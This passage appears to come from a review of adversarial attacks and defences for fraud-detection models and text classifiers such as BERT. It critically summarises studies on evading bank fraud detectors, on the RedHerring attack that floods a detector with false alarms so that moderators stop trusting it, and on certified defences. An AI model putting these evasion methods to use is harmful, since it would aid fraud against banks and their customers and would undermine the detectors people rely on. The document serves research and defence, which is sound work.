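Investigators can check only a small share of payments. Carminati and colleagues assume about 1%, so their detectors flag the 1% with the highest risk scores. A fraudulent payment that ranks just below that cut-off gets through, even though the model scores it riskier than almost every other payment.

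Attack software designed for images stops once the probability of fraud drops below 0.5. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* explains that banks usually set a much lower threshold because fraud is so rare. If the threshold is 0.05, the bank still blocks a payment that scores 0.4, but the software counts the attack as a success.

### Feature values that no payment can produce

Suppose a customer has made three payments today, worth €100 in total, and a thief now tries to send €400 from the account. The bank computes four features:

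| Feature | Value with the €400 payment | Value the attack asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | €400 | €400 |
| Payments today | 4 | 4 |
| Total today | €500 | €300 |
| Average today | €125 | €125 |

An attack such as FGSM treats each feature as a separate number, so it might lower only the total to €300. No payment can produce that combination, because the total has to equal the earlier €100 plus the new amount, and the average has to equal the total divided by four. To bring the total down to €300, the thief would have to send €200, which would also change the average to €75.

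Carminati and colleagues measured how well such attacks would work for an insider who could enter altered features directly into the bank's system. A simple gradient attack fooled a neural network 99.3% of the time, but only 16.1% of the altered inputs fooled a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote on the answer) that used the same data and features.

### Searching among possible payments

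Carminati and colleagues then tried an attack that searches among payments instead of feature values. The attacker trains a surrogate fraud detector, makes up a candidate payment and computes its features from the victim's history. The attacker can vary only the payment's amount and timing, and sends it only if the surrogate classifies it as legitimate.

The test used real transfers from one banking group, 548,833 from 2012–13 and 470,801 from 2014–15. Both datasets contained only legitimate payments, so the researchers worked with bank experts to add synthetic frauds, about 1% of the total. They trained six detectors on the later dataset and gave the attacker four levels of knowledge:

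- **Black-box:** The attacker has the older dataset and one month of the victim's payments.
- **Black-box with data:** The attacker also has the data used to train the detector, but doesn't know its features.
- **Gray-box:** The attacker has the older dataset and knows how the bank computes its features.
- **White-box:** The attacker knows everything, including the trained model.

The evasion rate in the table is the share of the attacker's payments that the detector let through. The ranges cover three plans with different numbers and sizes of payments. The last column gives the share of victims for whom the bank detected the attack.

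| Detector | Ordinary synthetic frauds missed | Evasion, black-box | Evasion, black-box with data | Evasion, gray-box | Attacks detected, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 60–63% | 57–59% | 52–65% | 68–93% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85–89% | 87–89% | 85–93% | 22–44% |
| XGBoost | 6% | 80–87% | 76–83% | 73–93% | 26–69% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 100% | 0–5% |
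| Active learning | 10% | 54–84% | 45–78% | 64–90% | 36–100% |
| Banksealer | 89% | 75–95% | 75–94% | Not tested | 6–26% |

XGBoost is a form of gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The active learning system combines a search for unusual payments with a random forest that learns from analysts' feedback. Banksealer is the system the bank was using at the time.

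Carminati and colleagues summarise the evasion rates as 60% to 100%, although some of their results are as low as 45%. The attack clearly worked against the random forest, which missed 4% of ordinary synthetic frauds but about 60% of the attacker's payments. The high rates for Banksealer are much weaker evidence that the attack worked, because Banksealer also missed 89% of ordinary frauds. The researchers tuned the other detectors but kept the bank's own settings for Banksealer. The comparison with ordinary frauds is rough, because their patterns of amounts and timing differed from those of the attacker's payments.

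In the white-box test, the evasion rate was 100% for every detector. This result follows almost directly from the test's design, because the attacker tries each payment on a copy of the bank's model and sends only those that pass. Against the random forest, the attacker had to drop more than 60% of the planned payments.

Partial knowledge of the bank's system made surprisingly little difference. One reason may be that even the black-box attacker had data from the same bank. The test doesn't measure how well a surrogate trained on another bank's customers would work.

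A thief who gets most payments past the detector can still be caught, because the thief sends several payments from each account and a single alarm can expose the attack. The random forest missed about 60% of the payments but detected the attack on at least 68% of victims. Carminati and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very risky for a real attacker and that a suitable bank dataset would be hard to obtain.

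### What if the attacker can't see the history?

Lunghi and colleagues object that few fraudsters can see a victim's payment history. Carminati and colleagues assume that the attacker gets this history through stolen login details or malware on the victim's device. For card fraud, this is much harder than stealing or copying a card and would be difficult to repeat for many victims.

Even then, some features would stay hidden from the attacker, such as the number of recent frauds at a payment terminal, which neither customers nor thieves normally know (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023, *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*). The bank also updates its model as customers' habits change, so a pattern that evades detection this month may fail later.

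FRAUD-RLA is an attack designed for these conditions. It divides a transaction into three parts:

$$x=\langle x_c,\ x_k,\ x_u\rangle$$

The attacker controls the features $x_c$, such as the transaction amount. They know but can't change $x_k$, such as the card type, and they don't know $x_u$, such as the card's past use.

A card thief can't practise on the bank's fraud detection model first, because every test is also a real fraudulent payment. If the bank blocks the payment, it may block the card too. The thief has to balance trying new payment patterns, which may work better, against repeating patterns that already work.

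Lunghi and colleagues treat this as a reinforcement-learning problem, in which a program learns from rewards. Each payment is a game with a single move. The program sees $x_k$, chooses $x_c$, and receives the reward

$$r = 1-f(x_c,\ x_k,\ x_u)$$

where $f$ is 1 if the system blocks the payment and 0 if it accepts it. The aim is to maximise the total reward over a fixed number of payments, so failures during learning count against the attack.

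A small neural network takes $x_k$ as input and outputs a probability distribution, from which the program draws $x_c$. The network also learns which features tend to vary together. For example, a high amount is more common in a luxury shop than in a café. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation then makes successful choices more likely, while limiting how much the distribution can change in one update.

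The comparison attack, mimicry, draws values from a distribution fitted to genuine transactions, so unlike FRAUD-RLA, it needs a sample of those transactions. The table gives average success rates over all attempts up to that point, including failures. In the simulated data, "no history features" means the attacker neither knows nor controls the features based on the customer's or terminal's past.

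| Data and attacker's control | Victim model | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, all features | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Simulated, all features | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Simulated, no history features | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulated, no history features | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
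| Real, a quarter of features | Random forest | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
| Real, a quarter of features | Neural network | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

The simulated tests without history features are probably closest to the position of someone with a stolen card. In these tests, the neural network failed almost completely, but the random forest still worked well. It accepted 28% of the attack's payments, barely more than with mimicry, and it already missed 18% of ordinary frauds. If 24% of the first 300 attempts succeeded, 228 would fail, and the thief could lose a card each time.

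Mimicry did better than FRAUD-RLA in several tests against random forests, although Lunghi and colleagues describe FRAUD-RLA as consistently better. On one artificial dataset, FRAUD-RLA's success rate was 47 percentage points lower than mimicry's.

The results on real payments are hard to interpret. The dataset's publisher had replaced most of the original fields with mathematical mixtures of them to protect privacy, so Lunghi and colleagues picked at random which features the attacker controlled. They also balanced all the datasets, although real fraud is rare, and left out categories such as the type of shop.

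The simulated bank also gives an immediate and final answer. A real bank may accept a payment and block the card later, after an investigator reviews it, so the attacker can't be sure which attempts succeeded. Lunghi and colleagues state that FRAUD-RLA isn't an immediate threat to any system in use.

### Adding payments to a customer's record

Some bank models use a long sequence of a customer's payments to predict something about the customer, rather than to classify a single payment. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* tests attacks on models of this kind, but not on any that predict fraud. In two of its datasets, the models predict the customer's age group; in a third, whether the customer will leave the bank; and in a fourth, whether they will default on a loan.

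The more realistic attacks in this study are append-only, meaning they add payments to the end of the sequence without changing the earlier ones. One version adds random payments, takes an FGSM step on their embeddings and replaces each with the closest real payment type. Another uses a language model trained on payment sequences to suggest plausible additions, then keeps the ones that most affect a surrogate model.

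The study reports that changing two payments or fewer fools a model at least 80% of the time, but its detailed results are more mixed. The table gives the share of predictions that changed when the victim and surrogate models were recurrent networks of the same design. The language-model attack added two payments and the gradient attack added four, except on credit default, where both added six.

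| What the model predicts | Accuracy before the attack | Language-model attack, surrogate | Gradient attack, surrogate | Gradient attack, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group, first dataset | 56% | 55% | 53% | 100% |
| Age group, second dataset | 66% | 88% | 81% | 95% |
| Customer leaves | 67% | 45% | 54% | 65% |
| Credit default | 86% | 27% | 56% | 86% |

When the attacker uses a surrogate model, the share of predictions changed reaches 80% only on the second age dataset. In a separate test on the first age dataset, adding one payment changed between 80% and 99% of predictions. The attacker in that test probably had access to the victim model, since adding four payments changed only 53% when the attacker used a surrogate.

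These figures include every changed prediction, even those that were wrong before the attack. The first age model got 44% of customers wrong before the attack, so some of the changes may have corrected mistakes. The attacks also worked best where the model's prediction was already uncertain, and a model with modest accuracy is likely to make many such predictions.

### Banks' models in a competition

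In *Designing an attack-defense game*, Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues (2023) set up a competition on a new dataset of payments labelled with credit default. Participants could change up to ten payments per customer, about 3% of a sequence. They had more freedom than in an append-only attack because they could replace payments the customer had already made.

The organisers scored models by ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If $s$ is the model's risk score, $x^+$ a random customer who defaulted and $x^-$ a random customer who didn't, then, ignoring ties,

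$$\text{ROC AUC}=P\big(s(x^+)>s(x^-)\big)$$

A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The measure suits rare events better than accuracy does. Only 4% of these customers defaulted, so a model that never predicted a default would be 96% accurate but useless.

The organisers' recurrent network started with an AUC of about 0.69. The best attack, which had full access to the network, cut this to about 0.25 after roughly two weeks of work. The network then gave the higher risk score to the wrong customer in about three out of four pairs.

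This drop in ranking quality is probably larger than real borrowers could cause. Participants altered the records of reliable customers as well as those of defaulters, and reliable customers have no reason to make themselves look like bad risks.

In the next stage, the leading participants attacked each other's models without seeing them, and ROC AUC fell by only about 0.05 on average. After the competition, Zaytsev and colleagues tested some of the best methods against each other. The attacks in the table tried 1,000 possible substitutions at each step and kept those that did the most damage to a chosen model.

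| Victim model | No attack | Attack designed on the recurrent network | Attack designed on boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.704 | 0.396 | 0.692 |
| Recurrent network, averaged over nine samples | 0.713 | 0.705 | 0.711 |
| Boosted trees | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.378 |
| Two boosted models | 0.743 | 0.741 | 0.425 |
| Five boosted models | 0.752 | 0.747 | 0.535 |
| Boosted models with a filter | 0.753 | 0.756 | 0.716 |

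Attacks barely transferred between the recurrent network and the boosted trees. But an attack designed on one boosted model greatly damaged a combination of two and seriously damaged a combination of five. Zaytsev and colleagues say the most effective defence is to keep the model secret. Their results suggest that secrecy works much less well if the attacker guesses the type of model, and boosted trees are a common choice for this kind of data.

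### Why do the transfer results disagree?

Attacks transferred weakly in the competition, whereas Carminati and colleagues found black-box evasion rates of 60% or more. Part of the gap comes from different measures of success. Suppose a fraudulent payment scores higher than 99.5% of legitimate ones, and an attack lowers this to 98%. If the bank inspects only the riskiest 1%, the payment now gets through and counts as a successful evasion. But its contribution to ROC AUC falls only from 0.995 to 0.98.

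The tasks also differ. In Carminati and colleagues' study, the attacker designs the payment that the detector will evaluate and can discard any candidate that looks risky. In the competition, attackers had to change a model's prediction about a customer by altering ten of about 300 payments.

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found a higher transfer rate in *Foe for Fraud*. They used FGSM to attack a logistic regression model trained on a public dataset of 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. The attack reduced the share of frauds the model caught from 92% to 56%. Of the 36 altered payments that fooled the model, 34 also fooled a random forest, a transfer rate of 94%.

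The rate leaves out the frauds that the logistic regression model still caught. The test set should have contained about 98 frauds, and the model caught roughly 90 of them before the attack. The attack started with those 90, so the 34 payments that fooled both models are about 38% of them.

Both models also used the same training data and features. The attack changed each of the 30 features by 2.2. In one example, a feature went from −0.002 to −2.202. Of the 30 features, 28 were the same kind of mathematical mixtures that FRAUD-RLA's test used, and nobody outside the dataset's publisher can tell what payment, if any, would produce the changed values.

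Allowing changes larger than 2.2 did no further damage, which is odd for logistic regression because a larger FGSM step should always lower the fraud score more. The remaining frauds may have had scores so close to 1 that the computer rounded the gradient to zero, in which case FGSM would have left them unchanged. Fok and colleagues suggest instead that large changes make the payments unrealistic.

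The 94% is far higher than the 16.1% that Carminati and colleagues found when they altered features directly, although in both tests the two models shared their data and features. This may be because Carminati and colleagues' simple attack changes one feature at a time and stops once the neural network is fooled by a set margin. Fok and colleagues change all the features at once, which may move a payment further from anything the random forest has learned to recognise as fraud. The two figures also measure different things, because only the 94% is limited to inputs that had already fooled the first model.

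Two studies tested fraud systems companies were using. One of them, Banksealer, let through at least 75% of the payments that Carminati and colleagues designed, but it also missed most ordinary frauds. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, every altered fraudulent transaction fooled the researchers' own model, but only 13.6% of the attacks worked against a production system. An attack's success against a model that researchers trained themselves can therefore be a poor guide to its success against a company's system.

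### Defences tested on transactions

The choice of model made a large difference. Carminati and colleagues found that random forests resisted attacks better than neural networks, as did Lunghi and colleagues. Even in Carminati and colleagues' white-box test, the largest loss was €7.7 million with the random forest, compared with €23.2 million with logistic regression. But decision trees aren't inherently safe, since the boosted trees in the competition fell to 0.378 when attackers targeted them directly.

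The strongest defence in the competition added a filter, a separate classifier that looks for payments an attacker has probably changed and removes them before the main model reads the sequence. With the filter, ROC AUC never fell below 0.71, and performance on unaltered data didn't drop. Zaytsev and colleagues trained the filter on examples from some of the attacks, so it might do worse against a new kind of attack.

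Averaging the recurrent network's predictions over nine random samples, each containing 90% of the customer's payments, also seemed to work well. The averaged model's score stayed near 0.70 even under a gradient attack designed for it. However, the published table doesn't include results for the substitution search run directly on this model, so gradient masking could explain the high score.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* tests two other defences. The first, adversarial training with about 15,000 altered sequences, made a model resist most of the attacks, but the language-model attack that replaces existing payments still worked. The second, a detector, recognised sequences with added payments 97% to 100% of the time. When the language model had replaced payments instead, the detector was right only 42% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

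The detector did best against attacks that add payments, which is encouraging because these are the more realistic kind. But half the sequences in the test were adversarial, while in practice almost none would be. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of honest customers, a bank with 100,000 customers would have to investigate about 1,000 false alarms, perhaps to find a handful of attacks.

Lunghi and colleagues are working on classifiers that rely mainly on features the attacker can't control or see. Results from the competition suggest that this could lower scores on unaltered data. Boosted trees that used only features an attack couldn't change scored 0.688 and 0.631 on the two halves of the unaltered test data, compared with 0.742 and 0.728 for boosted trees that used all the features.

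## Which defences work, and what can they guarantee?

Defences against adversarial inputs differ mainly in how much they can guarantee. Cleaning software undoes particular kinds of change. Adversarial training and detectors make known attacks succeed less often. A certified defence guarantees that no change within a stated budget will succeed, including changes nobody has tried, but the budgets researchers can certify leave out much of what a real attacker would do.

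### Cleaning the input

The simplest defence is to repair the input and leave the model unchanged. For text, spelling correction and character normalisation work well against typos and hidden characters. But a spelling checker can't catch attacks that use correctly spelled words, such as "A cute film with a sumptuous cast". Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* that attackers can avoid the patterns such software looks for.

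They also tested prompting a language model to undo any tampering before a BERT classifier reads the text, using PHEME, a collection of tweets that journalists had labelled as rumours or not. DeepWordBug's misspellings fooled the classifier 57% of the time without this step and 19% with it. For the strict version of TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms, the rate fell from 58% to 21%. A language model can therefore undo many synonym swaps that a spelling checker would miss, but the platform has to run it on every post.

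A numerical series can also be filtered. Suppose an attacker changes the thermometer readings 20.0, 20.1, 20.2 and 20.3 into the zigzag 20.5, 19.6, 20.7 and 19.8. Averaging each pair of neighbours gives 20.05, 20.15 and 20.25, the same as for the original readings. If the attacker instead adds 0.5 to every reading, the averages are all 0.5 too high, and further averaging can't remove the error.

### Training on adversarial inputs

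Adversarial training changes the model instead. Mądry and colleagues write its aim as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\Big]$$

The inner part is an attack that searches the budget $S$ for the most harmful perturbation. The outer part is ordinary training to lower the loss on the attacked inputs. Suppose a classifier gives a positive review a 0.94 probability of being positive, and an attack finds a version that gets only 0.31. The loss is 0.06 on the original and 1.17 on the altered version, so nearly all of the training signal comes from the altered version.

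With text, the bottleneck in adversarial training is the inner search for bad word swaps. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) considered this search too slow to run at every training step. They note that a slower, more thorough search still fooled models that Ebrahimi and colleagues had trained against a fast attack on characters. Training on randomly altered copies takes less computation but gives weaker protection. With four such copies per film review, a convolutional network's accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 7.9% to 35.2%.

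Another shortcut is to perturb the embeddings. A gradient step there is quick, and training can use the resulting vector even though it matches no word. But the model then trains on inputs no attacker could submit, and a real synonym may lie much further from the original word than the training steps reached. In the PHEME test, one fast method of this kind reduced the strongest attack's success rate only from 75% to 72%.

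For forecasts, the inner part is easy to calculate if the model is linear. Against the two-input model with weights of 0.6 and 0.3, changes of up to 1 unit in each input can always add 0.9 to the size of the error, so a clean error of 3 means a squared error of 9 without an attack and 15.21 with one. A second model has weights whose absolute values sum to only 0.4 and a clean error of 3.2, so its squared error is 10.24 without an attack and 12.96 with one. Ordinary training selects the first model and adversarial training selects the second, so the smaller error under attack comes with some loss of accuracy on clean data.

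Liu, Park and colleagues, who showed that altering a few series can worsen the forecast for another, built a defence on the same min-max objective. They train the forecaster alongside an attacking network that learns which series to change and by how much. As each adapts to the other, the forecaster should learn not to depend too heavily on any small group of other series.

### How much damage can one word do?

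*Single Word Change Is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2025), an MIT-led study, found that many successful attacks replaced or added only one word. On film reviews, 66% of the adversarial texts from CLARE changed just one word in this way. The same words also recurred across attacks. For example, inserting "online" repeatedly made a classifier mistake business news for technology news.

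They therefore gave every word $w$ a score $\kappa(w)$, the share of correctly classified texts whose label flips when $w$ replaces some word in them. A classifier's robustness is then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w\in V}\kappa(w)$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary. Computing this exactly for BERT on AG News took 197 hours on a graphics processor. It turned out that 95% of words could flip at least 6.5% of the news items, and on film reviews at least 12.4%. These scores ignore meaning, however. Putting "terrible" into a positive review may flip the label quite rightly.

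The attack built on these scores tries the 50 highest-scoring words at different positions, then picks a text that fools the classifier while staying fluent and close in meaning to the original by automatic measures. People surveyed by Xu and colleagues said the altered text kept its original label in 87% of cases for news and 93% for film reviews, compared with 80% and 69% for TextFooler. Calculating the scores requires the model's gradient, but an insider could do it once and pass the list of words to others, who would need no special access.

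The defence adds texts with single-word changes to the training data. Half of each batch consists of texts with the swap that the gradient ranks as most harmful. The rest is a mix of original texts, texts with random swaps, and texts with swaps that insert words typical of another label. The table gives the success rate of the single-word attack. A2T is an older adversarial training method.

| Classifier and task | Ordinary training | A2T | Single-word defence | Clean accuracy, ordinary and defended |
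|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 82.7% | 62.7% | 33.7% | 93.7%, 94.3% |
| BERT, film reviews (MR) | 93.5% | 69.3% | 61.8% | 87.7%, 87.5% |
| BERT, film reviews (SST-2) | 82.1% | 69.5% | 68.8% | 80.6%, 79.3% |
| BERT, hate speech | 92.1% | 87.3% | 64.4% | 94.5%, 93.7% |
| DistilBERT, AG News | 89.9% | 64.8% | 43.1% | 94.0%, 94.3% |
| DistilBERT, film reviews (MR) | 73.2% | 88.8% | 73.4% | 85.9%, 85.1% |
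| DistilBERT, film reviews (SST-2) | 85.1% | 80.5% | 73.0% | 78.7%, 78.2% |
| DistilBERT, hate speech | 94.2% | 89.5% | 68.4% | 93.3%, 92.0% |

On average, the defence lowered the attack's success rate by 30.4 percentage points for BERT and 21.2 for DistilBERT, and it reduced accuracy on unaltered text by at most 1.3 points. But changing one word still worked more than 60% of the time in six of the eight cases, and the defence did not help DistilBERT on one set of film reviews. The defence also lowered the success rates of attacks that may change several words in 20 of 24 tests.

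### Does the training carry over to new attacks?

Adversarial training needs examples of attacks, so it prepares a model mainly for the attacks its developers thought of. BeamAttack, for instance, changed most of the labels predicted by a RoBERTa model that had already undergone adversarial training, although many of the altered texts no longer meant the same thing as the originals.

Chai and colleagues used PHEME to compare defences against four attacks: DeepWordBug, the strict TextFooler, TREPAT and ExplainDrive, which makes changes at several levels. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

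| Defence | DeepWordBug | Strict TextFooler | TREPAT | ExplainDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 58% | 44% | 75% |
| Adversarial training | 51% | 49% | 40% | 63% |
| Training on perturbed embeddings | 56% | 57% | 44% | 72% |
| Cleaning by a language model | 19% | 21% | 20% | 35% |
| Averaging over rewordings | 16% | 16% | 23% | 32% |
| Averaging, with five classifiers | 12% | 15% | 15% | 20% |

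The last two rows show the paper's own method. A language model writes several rewordings of each post, the classifier scores the original and the rewordings, and the system averages the scores. An adversarial text usually depends on particular words, which rewording tends to remove. The method is clearly better than adversarial training but only slightly better than the simpler cleaner, which did better against TREPAT.

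They then built a fuller system that added adversarial training and learned how much weight to give each score. The three attacks it had trained on succeeded 10.6% of the time, and ExplainDrive, which it had not seen, succeeded 13.2% of the time. ExplainDrive was also the strongest attack on the undefended classifier, so its higher success rate may have nothing to do with being new to the system.

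### Detecting altered text

A detector leaves the classifier as it is and flags suspicious texts for a person to check. Frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS) relies on a habit of word-replacement attacks, which often choose rare synonyms because classifiers have seen few examples of them. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, describes how it works:

1. Find the words in the text that were rare in the classifier's training data.
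2. Replace each with a more common synonym.
3. Run the classifier on both versions.
4. Raise an alarm if the probability of the label it first chose has fallen by more than a set amount, 0.05 in Rusert's tests.

Suppose a classifier gives "A cute film with a sumptuous cast" a 0.56 probability of being negative. FGWS replaces "sumptuous" with the more common "magnificent", and the probability falls to 0.40. Because of this 0.16 drop, FGWS flags the text as adversarial. Replacing rare words in a genuine review would usually cause no such drop, because the classifier should give the same answer when it sees common synonyms.

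Rusert tested FGWS on equal numbers of original texts and texts altered by PWWS. It classified about 82% to 92% of texts correctly in 13 of 14 combinations of classifier and dataset. As with the detector for payment records, testing on equal numbers understates the burden of false alarms. FGWS raised false alarms on 12% to 20% of unaltered AG News items, depending on the classifier.

### An attack on the detector's reputation

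The RedHerring attack makes this problem worse by altering a text so that the detector raises an alarm while the classifier still gives the right label. A moderator who checks the alarm finds nothing wrong, and after enough such alarms may ignore the detector or switch it off.

The attack deletes each word in turn to find those the classifier depends on most. It then inserts a word suggested by BERT next to one of these, choosing one that triggers the detector without changing the classifier's label. This takes many queries and requires the probabilities from both systems, which a website would rarely reveal.

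Besides FGWS, Rusert attacked two other detectors. WDR removes words one at a time and looks for unusual changes in the classifier's scores. UAPAD adds a fixed perturbation to the input and flags the text if its label changes, because adversarial texts often lie close to the boundary between labels. The attack reduced detection accuracy by an average of 36 points for UAPAD, 39 for WDR and 61 for FGWS, although the detailed results give 39.0 for UAPAD and 62.3 for FGWS. The falls were largest on short texts. The classifiers themselves became slightly more accurate, because the attack rejects any word that would cause a wrong label.

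These false alarms correctly indicate that somebody has tampered with the text, but they wrongly suggest that the classifier's label can't be trusted. Three people who saw the texts with both systems' answers mostly sided with the classifier. They agreed with the detector on 41% of RedHerring's texts, compared with 67% of texts altered by PWWS and 87% of unaltered ones.

Retraining the detector on RedHerring's texts helped little. In three tests with WDR, accuracy rose from 3–11% to 12–16% when Rusert attacked the retrained version. A simple check on the classifier's confidence helped far more. Attacks that flip a label usually lower the classifier's confidence, while RedHerring leaves it high, so the system can ignore alarms when confidence is high. With a threshold of about 0.9, this check raised FGWS's accuracy on RedHerring's news items from 34.9% to 82.6%, but lowered its accuracy on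 PWWS's texts from 96.8% to 88.9%.

### Why the attacker has to know about the defence

An attacker who knows about the confidence check can keep replacing words after the label flips, until the classifier is confident in its wrong answer and the system ignores the alarm. Testing with ordinary PWWS texts can't reveal this weakness, because PWWS stops once the label is wrong.

Attackers can adapt to most defences. If the defence is a spelling checker, they can run the same checker and keep only the changes it doesn't correct. They can get past FGWS by choosing common synonyms, and past a defence that adds random noise by averaging their results over many random draws. A model can also easily score well because it was tested with the wrong attack. The forecasting model TimeMoE looked robust because its gradients were unhelpful to attackers, until it was tested with a query-based attack that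 didn't rely on them. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) argue in *Text-CRS* that defences without a proof work against particular attacks but fail once attackers adapt, and they give this as the main reason to want guarantees.

Chai and colleagues accept the principle and assume that attackers know the details of the system. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it is public. Yet when they tested their full system, they seem to have used the same set of adversarial texts for every defence. If so, no attack was adapted to the averaging over rewordings, and one that was could well beat the 13.2%.

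### Bounds on every combination of synonyms

A defender with a certified guarantee does not need to guess what the attacker will try. Jia and colleagues considered an attacker who can replace every word in a text with any of up to eight similar words. The median IMDB review then has $10^{31}$ possible versions, too many to check one by one.

Giving all similar words the same embedding would stop swaps between them from having any effect, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings. When Jia and colleagues followed the chains of similarity from word to word, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in a single group, which included both "excellent" and "terrible".

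One defence uses interval bounds. It draws a box around the embeddings of each word's permitted replacements, then calculates the lowest and highest values that each part of the network could produce from embeddings inside the boxes. If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case, no combination of permitted replacements can change the prediction.

A small example shows how this works and what it costs. Let "good" have the embedding $(1.0,\ 0.5)$, "decent" $(0.6,\ 0.9)$ and "great" $(1.4,\ 0.3)$. The box runs from 0.6 to 1.4 in the first number and from 0.3 to 0.9 in the second. Suppose the model's score is twice the first number plus the second, added to −1.8 from the rest of the review, and a total above zero means "positive". The lowest score inside the box is

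$$2\times 0.6+0.3-1.8=-0.3$$

so the method can't give a guarantee. In fact, the review is safe. The worst real word is "decent", which gives $2\times 0.6+0.9-1.8=0.3$. The lowest corner of the box, $(0.6,\ 0.3)$, belongs to no word at all.

This slack grows from layer to layer, and for an ordinary network it ruins the guarantee. Jia and colleagues therefore train the network to keep the bounds tight, by minimising

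$$(1-\lambda)\,L+\lambda\,L^{\max}$$

where $L$ is the normal loss, $L^{\max}$ is the upper bound on the loss over all permitted replacements, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. This replaces the attack in adversarial training with a bound that no attack can exceed. The table gives results for a convolutional network on IMDB.

| Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
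| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly altered copies | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true accuracy under the worst possible replacements lies between the two columns. For the network trained with interval bounds, the columns differ by less than one percentage point, so a stronger attack could lower its accuracy by no more than that. Training with interval bounds reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81% and took two to four times as long. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours.

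The method works poorly on deep networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that its bounds become too loose to be useful for BERT, so a company would have to use a weaker classifier to get the guarantee.

### A vote over altered copies

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier because it needs only the classifier's outputs. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes many copies of a text, randomly replaces words in each copy with similar ones, classifies every copy and returns the most common label.

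The guarantee comes from overlap. Each word has its own list of random replacements, and a synonym's list is mostly the same. If an attacker swaps "superb" for "sumptuous", the copies of the altered text therefore come from nearly the same pool as before, and most of the votes can't change. For each word $i$ that the attacker may swap, let $q_i$ be the smallest share of its list that also appears on a synonym's list. No attack can move any label's share of the vote by more than

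$$q = 1-\prod_i q_i$$

The label cannot change if the winner's share exceeds the runner-up's by more than $2q$, because the winner can lose at most $q$ and the runner-up can gain at most $q$.

Suppose a review has two words with synonyms, and their lists overlap by at least 90% and 95%. Then

$$q = 1-0.90\times 0.95 = 0.145$$

The classifier labels 920 of the 1,000 copies positive and 80 negative. The lead is $0.92-0.08=0.84$, which is above $2q=0.29$, so no choice of synonyms can flip the result. At worst, the positive share falls to 0.775. If the vote had been 620 to 380, the lead of 0.24 would be too small to guarantee the result, because the worst case would be 47.5% positive to 52.5% negative. Since the 1,000 copies are only a sample, SAFER also allows a margin for sampling error, typically set so that it wrongly issues a certificate at most 1% of the time.

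On IMDB, SAFER guaranteed 87.35% accuracy with BERT. Without the defence, BERT scored 91% on clean reviews and 20.1% under TextFooler. SAFER's results depend heavily on the size of the replacement lists. With a convolutional network and lists of 20 words, clean accuracy was 88.5% but guaranteed accuracy was only 65.6%, because short lists overlap less. With 100 words, the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%. With 1,000, both fell below 68% because the copies hardly resembled the review.

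SAFER did worse in other tests. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found that SAFER gained some robustness only when its clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82%, and attributed this to replacement lists that link unrelated words. The paper's newer method guaranteed 76.45% on IMDB, more than its rivals, so SAFER's 87.35% must depend on its particular setup. Guaranteed accuracies are comparable only when the attacker may use the same synonyms.

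*Text-CRS* extends smoothing to attacks that reorder, insert or delete words, using a different kind of random change for each. It reports an average guaranteed accuracy of 81.7%. *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models by substituting similar words.

*AdaptDel* (2025) covers all edits up to a certain number using only random token deletion. The classifier votes across many copies of a text, each with different tokens deleted. If each copy loses 90% of its tokens, a token the attacker changed or inserted is missing from 90% of the copies and can't affect their votes. With five edits, $0.9^5\approx59\%$ of copies are untouched, so the attacker can shift at most 41% of the vote. A label with 92% support would keep at least 51% and still win, but a sixth edit could make it lose. The attacker may use any words, not just synonyms, but the classifier has to label each copy from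 a tenth of the text's tokens, which is hard for a tweet. *AdaptDel* therefore allows the deletion rate to vary.

### What a guarantee leaves out

A guarantee covers only the types and amount of change it was defined for. A synonym certificate does not cover a typo, an added phrase or a synonym missing from the list. None of these methods covers a free paraphrase, such as rewriting "SHOCKING: officials HIDE the deadly truth" as sober newspaper prose. *Text-CRS* explicitly excludes attacks that rewrite sentences. Rewriting 20 words would also exceed any realistic limit on the number of edits.

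The synonym list can also be wrong. Automatically generated lists treat "urge" as a synonym of "recommend" in every sentence, so a certified classifier will keep its label even where the swap changes the meaning. A certificate does not show that the original label was right, so researchers count only correct answers towards guaranteed accuracy.

Smoothing may still protect a text that has no certificate, but this protection isn't guaranteed. In the PHEME test, the strict TextFooler fooled a classifier defended with SAFER 47% of the time, compared with 58% for undefended BERT, and ExplainDrive fooled the defended classifier 61% of the time. These results don't contradict the proof, because the attacks could use changes outside SAFER's lists and many of the tweets may not have qualified for a certificate.

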